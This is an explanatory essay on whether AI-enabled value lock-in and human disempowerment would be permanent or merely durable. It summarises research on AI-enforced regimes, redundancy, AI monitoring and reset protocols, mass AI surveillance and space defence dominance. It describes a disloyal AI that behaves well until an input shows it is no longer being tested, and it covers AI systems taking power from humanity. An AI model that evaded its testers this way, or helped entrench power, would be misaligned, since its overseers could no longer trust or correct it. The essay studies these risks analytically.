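# Whether AI-enabled value lock-in and human disempowerment are permanent or merely durable

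## What lock-in, disempowerment and permanence mean

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of that future, which had been open until then, is very unlikely to change. AI has drawn attention to the idea because every government and creed so far has depended on people, who die, change their minds and raise children who disagree with them, whereas software need not do any of these things. Some researchers conclude that AI could hold a set of values in place for millions of years, or could permanently end human control over the direction of civilisation. Others expect any such order to last a while and then end, as earlier ones did. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "locked in", "disempowered" and "permanent" in different ways.

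### Two cases

Suppose that some years after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human), a single government dominates the world, and its leaders write a constitution that they want to hold indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how they could do this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. They would build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, defer to that AGI in disputes, and watch for anyone making robots with other loyalties. They would store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several places. Because the working systems keep learning, they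 would periodically reload the original to check that the others still hold to their original goals.

In a quieter case, nobody seizes power or writes a constitution. Firms hand work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper, and ministries do so because they are faster. People become rich and healthy and still vote, but the economy no longer needs their labour, the state no longer needs their taxes or military service, and their votes change nothing important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes such a process, in which each act of delegation may be reasonable and people keep formal authority after losing the influence behind it.

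Either arrangement could in principle end. A later leader might repeal the constitution, or the enforcing AGI might slowly come to interpret it differently. In the second case, the comfortable public might organise and take back the ministries. We can nearly always imagine a way out, so how likely it is, and over how many years, matters much more than whether it is possible.

### Defining lock-in

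*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in as an event that reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. There is notable uncertainty before the event, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability after it. These probabilities are the forecasts of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats things like the weather as random. The definition includes human extinction, and also a wave of space settlement in which independent groups leave in different directions and can never again coordinate.

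Value lock-in is the special case of lock-in that concerns values. Before it, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Society can still change in other ways. For example, the constitution in the first case could lock in the values of everyone with power while leaving most of life alone.

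The philosopher Toby Ord uses an older definition, based on what people are able to do, in which lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". Lock-in is central to his account of existential catastrophe (extinction, or another event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this definition requires specifying whose abilities count. The enforcing AGI in the first case controls every weapon in the world and could stop enforcing the constitution tomorrow, but its makers built it not to want to. It is unclear whether change is impossible in that case, so Finnveden et al. drop ability and ask only what will probably happen. They acknowledge that their definition does not separate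 a ruler who rashly locks in a first guess from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he would rather not rely on the term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, yet some of the scenarios he most wants to capture are ones where those in power could change course but never do. Defining it as the persistence of a state of society also misses early events that can matter enormously without preserving anything in particular. Whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power, for example, might shape the whole future even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically. He therefore prefers "persistent path dependence". Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone otherwise, and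 it is persistent when the effects last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp threshold.

### Three senses of "no escape"

"There is no escape" can mean that escape is physically impossible, or that those in power could change course but don't, like the rulers MacAskill describes. Extinction is inescapable in the first sense, and so perhaps is the separation of settlers who have travelled too far apart to act together. No change of heart or shift in power would reverse either.

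It can also mean that nobody who wants to end the situation can do so. This is probably what most people picture when they imagine an eternal dictatorship, where the population hates the regime but constant policing keeps them from removing it.

It can also mean that nobody with the power to create a way out wants one. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, training an AGI to imitate him closely and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, who could back reform but would not want to. A regime might go further and design its citizens to endorse it, and then it would not need to watch them.

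Change is still physically possible in both opening cases, but the people who might want it can't bring it about, and the systems that could have no motive to do so. Anyone who calls either case permanent is therefore making a claim about power and motives, and has to defend it over unprecedented stretches of time. The evidence also differs between senses of permanence. The balance of force determines whether a rebellion could win, but even overwhelming force doesn't help an AI system keep the same goals, which depends on how its values hold up as it learns.

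### Disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses that "disempowerment" can cover. Domination occurs when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation occurs when people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement occurs when humanity, as a species, loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Prosperous people may be free of incapacitation and still wholly disenfranchised. Disenfranchisement is the loss that matters for the long-run future, so disempowerment here means that humans survive but no longer have effective influence over the direction of civilisation.

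This standard is demanding because, as Bales defines it, a single human dictator ruling the world by whim would be enough to keep humanity from being disenfranchised, however wretched everyone else was. So either value lock-in or disempowerment can occur without the other. In the first case, a human still has some control as long as a living leader can amend the constitution. If the founders die and nobody can amend it, humans have lost their say over whatever it covers, even though the values it enforces began as human ones. In the second case there may be no value lock-in, because the AI systems in charge could compete and change their aims forever while humans had no say.

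The essay *Levels of Doom* observes that readers take "disempowerment" to mean either extinction or a rather good future, since many people already feel both powerless and fine. It warns that people then answer arguments about extinction with "but we'd probably survive", which doesn't address the worry about losing control.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if humans have lost meaningful influence and no realistic means of restoring it will ever return. They distinguish how much influence people have at a given moment from the probability that people will lose it for good. A society might have almost no influence today but a decent chance of recovering it. Even a century without influence would not prove that the loss is permanent, because proof would require explaining why people would remain unable to restore it.

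### Permanent, durable and the hazard rate

A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, whereas a durable one lasts very long by historical standards but ends with much of the future remaining. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call both "lock-in" if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. Their example of a non-permanent lock-in ends after a billion years, when Earth's descendants meet an alien civilisation.

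Statisticians who study lifetimes have a tool for telling the two apart, and Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, lays it out clearly. The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still standing ends in the next year. (Strictly it is a rate at each instant, but for small numbers the difference hardly matters.) If the hazard in some year is 1%, the regime gets through that year with probability 0.99. To find the chance of getting through many years, multiply the yearly chances together. For a small hazard h, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. So the chance of surviving to time t is

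S(t) = exp(−the sum of the hazard up to t).

A regime's chance of surviving a given period depends only on the sum of its yearly hazards over that period. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the sum after 1,000 years is 10, so the chance of surviving that long is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. The same regime has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its hazards over that time can sum to no more than about 0.69, an average of about 7 in 10 million a year.

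If a regime's hazard is constant, even at one in a trillion, the sum of that hazard over time keeps growing and the regime's chance of survival goes to zero. To have any chance of lasting forever, a regime needs a hazard that falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite over endless time. The table compares three regimes that each start with a hazard of 1% a year.

| How the hazard behaves | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
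|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 0.005% | practically zero | zero |
| Falls slowly: 0.5% after 100 years, 0.1% after 900, and so on as 1/(100 + t) | 9% | 0.01% | zero |
| Halves every 50 years | 49% | 49% | 49% |

In the bottom row the sum never exceeds 0.72, so 49% of such regimes would never end. Ord notes that the textbook definition of a hazard rate excludes this case because it assumes that everything ends eventually. If we allow it, the chance of lasting forever rises with age, reaching about 70% for a halving regime that survives its first 50 years. A government that used each secure decade to make the next one more secure might have a hazard rate that falls in this way.

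Civilisations end too, so a regime can count as permanent if it lasts as long as civilisation does. If civilisation has a million years left, a regime with a constant one-in-10-million chance of ending each year has about a 90% chance of lasting that long, and would count as permanent. If civilisation has a trillion years left, the same regime is merely durable, because it will almost certainly end before most of that time has passed.

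The hazards from separate causes of collapse add together. Suppose AI enforcement eliminated the risk of rebellion, but each year there was still a one-in-a-million chance that the rulers would change their minds. The regime would have only an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years. A case for permanence therefore has to address every way the regime could end, including changes in what its rulers want.

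Nobody will know the hazard of an AI-enforced regime when it is founded, and this uncertainty changes estimates of how long it will last. Ord considers a hazard that is constant but unknown, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. If the maximum is 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 10%, because the hazard might be far below the maximum. The longer the regime survives, the lower an observer should estimate its hazard to be, since a fragile regime would probably have ended by then. But this estimate can fall every century while the actual hazard stays the same, and a regime with a constant hazard above zero will eventually end.

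### Who holds which position

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AGI would make it feasible to keep a wide variety of values in force for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about whether anyone will build systems that do this. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will have persistently path-dependent effects. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

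*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as likely that, if present AI development soon leads to AGI, humanity will permanently lose control but survive with a good quality of life. Bales is more guarded, since the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and he finds the case for expecting that speculative.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal software would bring stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still consider it lock-in if it lasted until then.

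## The case that AI could hold a set of values in place for millions of years

Firms and nations outlive their members, as Hanson says, but people still run them, and people change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution in which AI systems do all the essential work, so it doesn't depend on anyone's continued agreement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued in 2021 that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, he called his case for that stability "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* gave the argument a fuller treatment, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)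 describes it as the best extended discussion of lock-in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly claim that well-resourced people who wanted a very stable institution could develop the technology for one, though perhaps not until some time after AGI arrives. They allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could never revise. They also suspect that extreme stability could take less effort than the elaborate measures they describe.

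### Storing values as minds

A written constitution doesn't settle questions its drafters never imagined. Nobody can find out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about genetic engineering, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing a mind instead. This could be a whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person did, or an AGI that has spent a long time talking with the founders about how they would want their principles applied in unusual cases.

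Suppose the constitution in the earlier example gives rights to "citizens", and 300 years later somebody asks whether an emulated person is one. The institution would start up the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The mind would have had no career or colleagues since the founding, so nothing could have weakened its convictions.

The method would work for many kinds of values. The mind could hold a rule that all major decisions must be democratic, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or an instruction to do whatever some group of people would have wanted. The method would not work for values that imply lock-in is wrong.

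### The arithmetic of redundancy

A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, and stray radiation or a failing chip will now and then flip one of them. Error correction deals with this by storing the string several times and going by the majority. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, and the copies go wrong independently, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies are. The chance of that is

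3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold, so the error rate falls exponentially while the resources needed grow linearly.

Someone also has to compare the copies regularly and correct any that differ from the majority, or errors will accumulate until the majority is unreliable. In the paper's forum discussion, Finnveden calculated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. The calculation assumes a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day, and a majority vote among the copies once a day.

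| Copies of each bit | Chance the majority is wrong, if each copy is wrong 1% of the time | A petabyte after a billion years of daily votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | unreadable |
| 3 | 0.03% | a million or two wrong bits |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 in 10,000 chance of any error |

Larger accidents, such as an earthquake or a careless deletion, can destroy all the data at a site. Finnveden therefore adds backups at five sites, assuming that each site loses its data about once every three years and that the others restore it within a day. The chance that at least one site is intact at every moment for a billion years is then about 99.96%. With five copies at each site, this requires 25 copies in all, which would be a heavy burden for everything a civilisation ever computed but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers.

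Minds have to run as well as be stored, and processors make mistakes too. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1952 that a machine built from unreliable parts can still compute reliably if it does each step on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common result. If a computation has w steps, the chance of any mistake is at most w times the chance of a mistake at one step. Extra copies shrink the chance of a mistake at each step exponentially, so the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of w to keep the overall risk fixed. The total work is then of the order of w log w. Going from a million steps to a trillion requires only about twice as much redundancy per step.

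Voting works only if the components fail rarely enough, because above a certain failure rate errors appear faster than voting removes them. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023), von Neumann's design tolerated a failure rate of about 0.7% per component, and later work raised the limit to one in six for a restricted class of circuits. Ordinary hardware has a far lower failure rate than either limit.

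The weak point is the assumption that copies fail independently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is fair for small hardware faults, but it fails for bigger ones, because a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. If a single event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spoiling all the copies together, adding more copies cannot bring the chance of error below 0.01%. In the five-site estimate, all the sites fail on the same day by coincidence about once in three trillion years. A war or a bad software update that reached all five once in ten million years would make them fail together hundreds of thousands of times more often. Identical minds that meet the same misleading argument may also make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not reveal it.

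So redundancy removes accidental corruption almost completely, and whether the values last depends on events that could affect every copy at once.

### Work without people

Every past regime has needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might desert, strike or join a coup. In the scenario Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, AI systems would do everything the regime needs to survive, from commanding the army to generating electricity. Humans who disliked the regime could no longer hurt it by refusing to work and would have to attack it instead.

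This only helps if the AI systems are more dependable than the people they replace. Nearly every human official also wants things like status or survival, whereas designers who understood how AI systems acquire goals could build one that cared about little besides its task. They could test it in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any power, and perhaps read its intentions from its internal computations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a regime can hardly guarantee that its human supporters will always stay loyal, but could much more easily guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters.

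Size doesn't look like a serious obstacle. China's government already administers close to a fifth of humanity with human officials, and AI administrators could be copied wherever the institution needed them.

### Keeping the AI systems faithful

Error correction can't stop an AI system from changing its aims when it learns something new, even if the system processes every bit correctly. Designers could protect an AGI's values if they could store them in a separate file that learning never changed, but those values might be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, as human values are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore try to design an institution that would keep its values even if some of its members' values changed.

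The simplest measure is to reset systems often. An AI clerk that handles short cases can return to a thoroughly tested state after each one. An AI engineer needs to remember months of work, so copies of the same system that know less about the project would monitor it and approve each new design. They might not understand every detail, but they could block anything catastrophic.

For a high-stakes decision, the institution would start several copies of the original judge, describe the situation to each in a different way, and have them debate it. If their verdicts depended on the order in which they heard the evidence, something other than the founding values would be determining the decision. A less informed copy could also review a summary of a more informed copy's plan and raise the alarm if the plan broke a rule the founders never wanted broken. It would need to be cautious about raising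 the alarm, because a summary that omits a crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible.

A disloyal system might behave well until it was sure that nobody was testing it. The testers would be at least as capable as the system, so they should notice most of the clues it could use, but they couldn't fake every input. For example, the factors of certain huge numbers are practically impossible to find but easy to check, so a system could behave well until it saw them. The institution would closely supervise any system that received an unprecedented input, and would rely on tools for reading the system's thoughts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough for this.

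Some of these practices would be deeply wrong if the AI systems could suffer. The paper sets this concern aside, partly because an unscrupulous regime might not care.

### Stopping thought

Some arguments may reliably turn AI systems against the founding values or leave the judges in endless disagreement. A sufficiently fearful institution could avoid such arguments by settling the immediate question with a safe but second-rate option, then training a weak AI system to recognise the troublesome argument and keep everyone else away from it.

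The institution could go further and stop philosophy altogether. In the forum discussion, Finnveden suggests that most AI systems could do narrow jobs and a few could advance engineering, while none did anything that looked like ethics. "This seems like a bad idea," he adds. The most extreme option is to halt technology and social change as well, so that no new kinds of situations arise. The systems would then hardly need to learn anything, which would remove the main source of drift. But an institution that did this too early might never be able to leave Earth.

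Stopping philosophy may matter more to the argument than it first appears, because institutions that think hard enough about ethics might all end up with much the same values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that, if so, their claim that many different values could last would be true only of institutions that refuse to think about some questions.

One reader objected that the feasibility of lock-in means little without knowing how much value it would sacrifice. If the only workable method loses 99% of what the universe could have been worth, that loss matters more than the feasibility. The same reader doubted that anyone could stop philosophy while continuing engineering, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. The first objection seems right about ambitious founders, who would have a lot to lose. It is weaker for a dictator who mainly wants to be obeyed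 on Earth and might prefer a world without philosophy.

### Rivals and the cost of watching everyone

Finally, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that no outsider on Earth could overthrow a dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic power over the whole civilisation. They assume that the institution can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes and is determined to keep its position.

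At the extreme, a regime could assign every person an AI guard at least as capable as a human one. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one guard would cost about $88,000 a year and eight billion would cost $700 trillion, around seven times what the world economy produced that year. There were also only enough chips for a few million guards. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The total would fall to about $2 trillion a year within ten years at the faster rate, but would still be about $20 trillion after twenty years at the slower one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to push the price down faster and make society far richer, so that even surveillance on this scale would take a small share of output. The estimate assumes that the computing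 power of a human brain is enough to run a guard as good as a human.

The institution could probably manage with much less. It would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or settling parts of space it didn't control. It could let people say almost anything, because public opinion can't bring down a regime whose soldiers and officials are all loyal machines. It could even let them vote on whatever the founders had left open.

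Unaligned AI systems would be harder to watch than people. A guard may not understand what a more capable system is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. The main uncertainty the paper identifies here is cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a more divided world would survive.

All of this assumes a dominant institution. The paper claims only that such an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. In the forum discussion, Finnveden accepts that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. But he sees a non-trivial chance that a dominant institution will arise, and also a non-trivial chance that rivals will either agree on a stable compromise or each become stable on their own, for instance because defence is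 much easier than attack. Alien civilisations are the only rivals that the argument can't rule out.

### Natural disasters

Ord has estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning to trust only the order of magnitude of such figures. His estimate amounts to one in a million per year, which is very low by human standards, but a civilisation facing that risk has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting ten million. To hold values in place for millions of years, an AI-run order would therefore have to be much hardier than humanity is.

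Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI systems could survive natural disasters that threaten humanity. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger people mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks the sun for years and kills the plants that people and animals eat. AI systems could run through the darkness on nuclear power or stored fuel. Germs can't infect them, and computer viruses are unlikely to arise by accident, because biological viruses evolve through copying errors and error correction would almost eliminate those in computers. An asteroid large enough to melt the Earth's surface would destroy the AI systems too, but such impacts are extremely rare, and future technology could probably deflect one. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, which leaves plenty of time to move.

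Ord's figure fits our species' survival record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reason that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. If our ancestors faced the same risk throughout the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, it is probably below 1 in 870,000. Ord co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on his figure, but its method doesn't depend on listing every hazard.

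Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, replies that this long record is weak evidence about modern civilisation, because the damage from a natural event depends on what it hits. This applies even more to an order that runs on data centres, which none of our ancestors had. Baum also counts space weather among the dangers. Solar storms did no harm to hunter-gatherers, but a severe one could damage power grids on several continents at once, so backups in different places could fail together.

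A disaster can also topple a regime without causing extinction. Well-protected copies of the regime's values would probably survive a few years without electricity, but its dominance might not, unless it had also protected its power stations, factories and weapons. A prudent institution would have centuries to do that, so natural disasters seem a manageable threat over millions of years. This conclusion rests more on what the institution could build than on humanity's past luck.

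### An easier alignment problem

The scheme depends on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody had solved this problem when they wrote, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively simple version of it.

Researchers usually worry about aligning systems far more intelligent than their overseers, but human-level AI would be enough to run a stable institution. They also usually want alignment methods efficient enough that careful developers can keep up with careless ones. A dominant institution could forbid unaligned AI, so it could use slow and wasteful methods, and might spend years studying the inner workings of one system before using it. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' perfectly. Founders might prefer an AGI that mostly shared their values, and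 never had to hand over power again, to a long line of human successors who each understood those values slightly differently. An AGI that enforces a weapons ban can disagree with its makers about borderline cases as long as it stops flagrant violations.

These concessions are possible only once the institution is dominant. Until then, its founders may be racing against others and would need alignment methods that work under competitive pressure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that if developers deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards.

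If alignment fails, people could still agree not to build misaligned AI systems, but the paper argues that such systems would more likely end up ruling the world in place of ordinary, changeable human governments. A sceptic who rejects the lock-in argument because they doubt alignment will succeed therefore has no reason to feel reassured about human control. The paper leaves open whether a world ruled by misaligned AI would be stable.

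### How confident the paper is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they have a solid case that an institution could preserve its values as information and that a dominant institution could withstand disasters and rivals. They are less sure that AI systems would act faithfully on those values for millions of years. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

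Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without changing at all. It would not have to invent anything, and could refuse to consider any question that might unsettle it. Lasting billions or trillions of years would mean travelling to other stars, perhaps meeting aliens, and relying on physics that humans have studied for only a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident in the weaker claim that the possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

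## The case that short-lived rule can grow into permanent rule

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution whose founders want their values to last and spend heavily to ensure it. Most governments have the smaller ambition of still being in power in ten years. MacAskill's Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, argues that this smaller ambition may be enough to shape the very long-term future, even if nobody involved plans that far ahead.

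The essay answers a common objection that the effects of nearly everything people do eventually "wash out", except for extinction, which nobody can undo. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post about people who give great weight to the far future, expresses this doubt, holding that consequences tend to fade, often within years and especially over centuries and millennia.

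Societies have always been in flux, which seems to support the sceptics. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't show that change will continue forever, and compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that change can end. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it down, so MacAskill also has to identify something that would slow political change. He suggests technologies that give people more control over what comes after them, and developments that leave fewer things to upset their plans.

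### Causes of change that could disappear

Regimes often change because rulers die. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. MacAskill cites both queens to show how readily rulers try to stamp out rival beliefs, but the example also shows how such efforts fail, because Mary's policy barely outlived her. A ruler who didn't age, or who ran as software, would never need a successor. Such a ruler would also have more reason to preserve the regime, because even an entirely selfish immortal would want it to last, whereas a mortal dictator must care about something beyond himself to want it to survive him. Even the sceptical post accepts that immortality could matter, since dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died of natural causes.

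MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and desires, most easily if they are digital. This would remove persuasion as a cause of change, even for an immortal ruler who might otherwise have a change of heart. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever move him, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to make themselves permanently abhor views their neighbours find unacceptable. Someone who makes himself want to obey a religious teacher, and want to keep that desire, is unlikely ever to reverse the choice. But self-editing matters in the very long run only if the people who do it also keep their power.

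Populations change their views partly because new generations replace old ones. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views take over, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work similarly. But most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could use this power to produce contented subjects. A free society could also end moral progress unintentionally if everyone made sure that the next generation shared the respectable opinions of the day. No young people would then find those opinions strange, and there would be no tyrant whose overthrow could restart progress.

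New inventions have also repeatedly upset established powers. These upsets should become rarer as less remains to be discovered, and will stop if civilisation reaches technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could. Better forecasting would also help leaders avoid blunders that cost them power. But MacAskill expects many of the important inventions to arrive within years or decades of AGI, so a new regime would face extraordinary upheaval when it was least established. The later stability would benefit whoever was still in power by then.

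Competition is another source of change, because states imitate, outperform and conquer one another. If one country, company or coalition dominated the world, this pressure would disappear. The dominant power might still reform itself or give up control. MacAskill thinks a dictator is unlikely to reflect much, partly because moral progress often comes from having to defend one's views in open debate, which a world dictator would never have to do. Even a non-dictatorial world government would face less pressure to change, since it would have no other states to compete with.

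### Defence that beats attack

A world of many powers could also become permanent if none of them could take anything from another. Scholars of international relations call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Nuclear weapons can have this effect, even though they only destroy, because they deter much stronger states from attacking. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, space settlement might make the advantage last. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that a star system would be easier to hold than to take, though he isn't confident.

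An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, probably in full view of the defender. It couldn't aim accurately from home, because its picture of the target would be years out of date and the defender could keep moving things at random. The defender could surround its star system with dust, which would be deadly to anything arriving near the speed of light. It might also credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture.

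In a video recorded in March 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours applies similar reasoning to whole galaxies, following an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Wiblin imagines an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. A laser that pooled the energy of many stars could destroy a planet in well under a second, and it would arrive without warning. But when it arrived, the information used to aim it would be five million years old. Stars and planets move predictably over that time, so a careful defender would move its people and machines away from them, into billions of habitats on random courses. Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards those habitats, but a defender who saw the launch would have about a quarter of a million years to prepare and would only need to nudge each projectile slightly off course.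 Invasion fleets would be even easier to spot, because they would have to brake for thousands of years with their exhaust pointing at the defender.

Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a race to settle space lasting a few million years could determine who owns most of the universe. That race might begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, each carrying an AGI and robots that could build an industrial base. If the first to arrive could claim ownership, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would hold nearly everything afterwards. An auction would favour the richest, and even a scheme based on principles could use the wrong ones.

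Commenters on Wiblin's transcript object that an attacker with a billion-year head start might send more projectiles than the defender could deflect, or might have engines with no visible exhaust. One commenter compares the analysis to early expectations that aircraft would be stable, like boats in the sky, when they needed constant, skilled piloting. The worry grows over longer periods, because defence would have to keep its advantage for billions of years and a single discovery about how to attack could end it.

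Defence dominance prevents only change by conquest. MacAskill points out that it wouldn't amount to lock-in by itself, because ideas could still spread between systems that never fought.

Having so many independent powers is also dangerous. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that one of them would almost inevitably start a catastrophe that could destroy a galactic civilisation. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, in which a patch of space would collapse into a lower-energy state and spread, destroying everything in its path. Even if each of a billion settled systems had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting such a catastrophe in any year, there would be an even chance of one within about 700 years. Stone thinks only an extremely widespread and effective system of governance could prevent this.

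In reply, a commenter called Lukas doubts that self-replicating machines would end a galactic civilisation. Lukas also thinks very capable AI will probably arrive well before interstellar settlement, leaving plenty of time to find solutions if people solve alignment. One solution would be to send AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything so dangerous. The monitors would have to enforce the same prohibitions in every system for as long as the danger lasted, so avoiding Stone's problem this way would mean locking in those prohibitions, though that lock-in might be narrow and welcome.

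### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need any of these technologies when it takes power. MacAskill's term "lock-in escape velocity" adapts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises faster than people age. Someone alive at that point could live indefinitely, even though no treatment yet existed that could keep them alive that long. Similarly, suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on.

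In a simple model, a regime's first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, so n terms take 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every term, its chance of completing n terms is 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this regime with one whose chance of falling halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%.

| Terms completed | Years since founding | Still standing, if the risk is 10% every term | Still standing, if the risk halves every term |
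|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 6% | 81% |
| No limit | for ever | 0% | 81% |

Suppose a regime's first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% risk of falling in each term. Every such regime eventually falls, about half of them within seven terms, but their average lifetime is infinite. A regime has a 90% chance of completing the first term, which adds 9 years to the average, and an 81% chance of completing the second, which adds about 16. The third adds about 29, and every later term adds 1.8 times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. A few extremely long-lived regimes account for nearly all of it.

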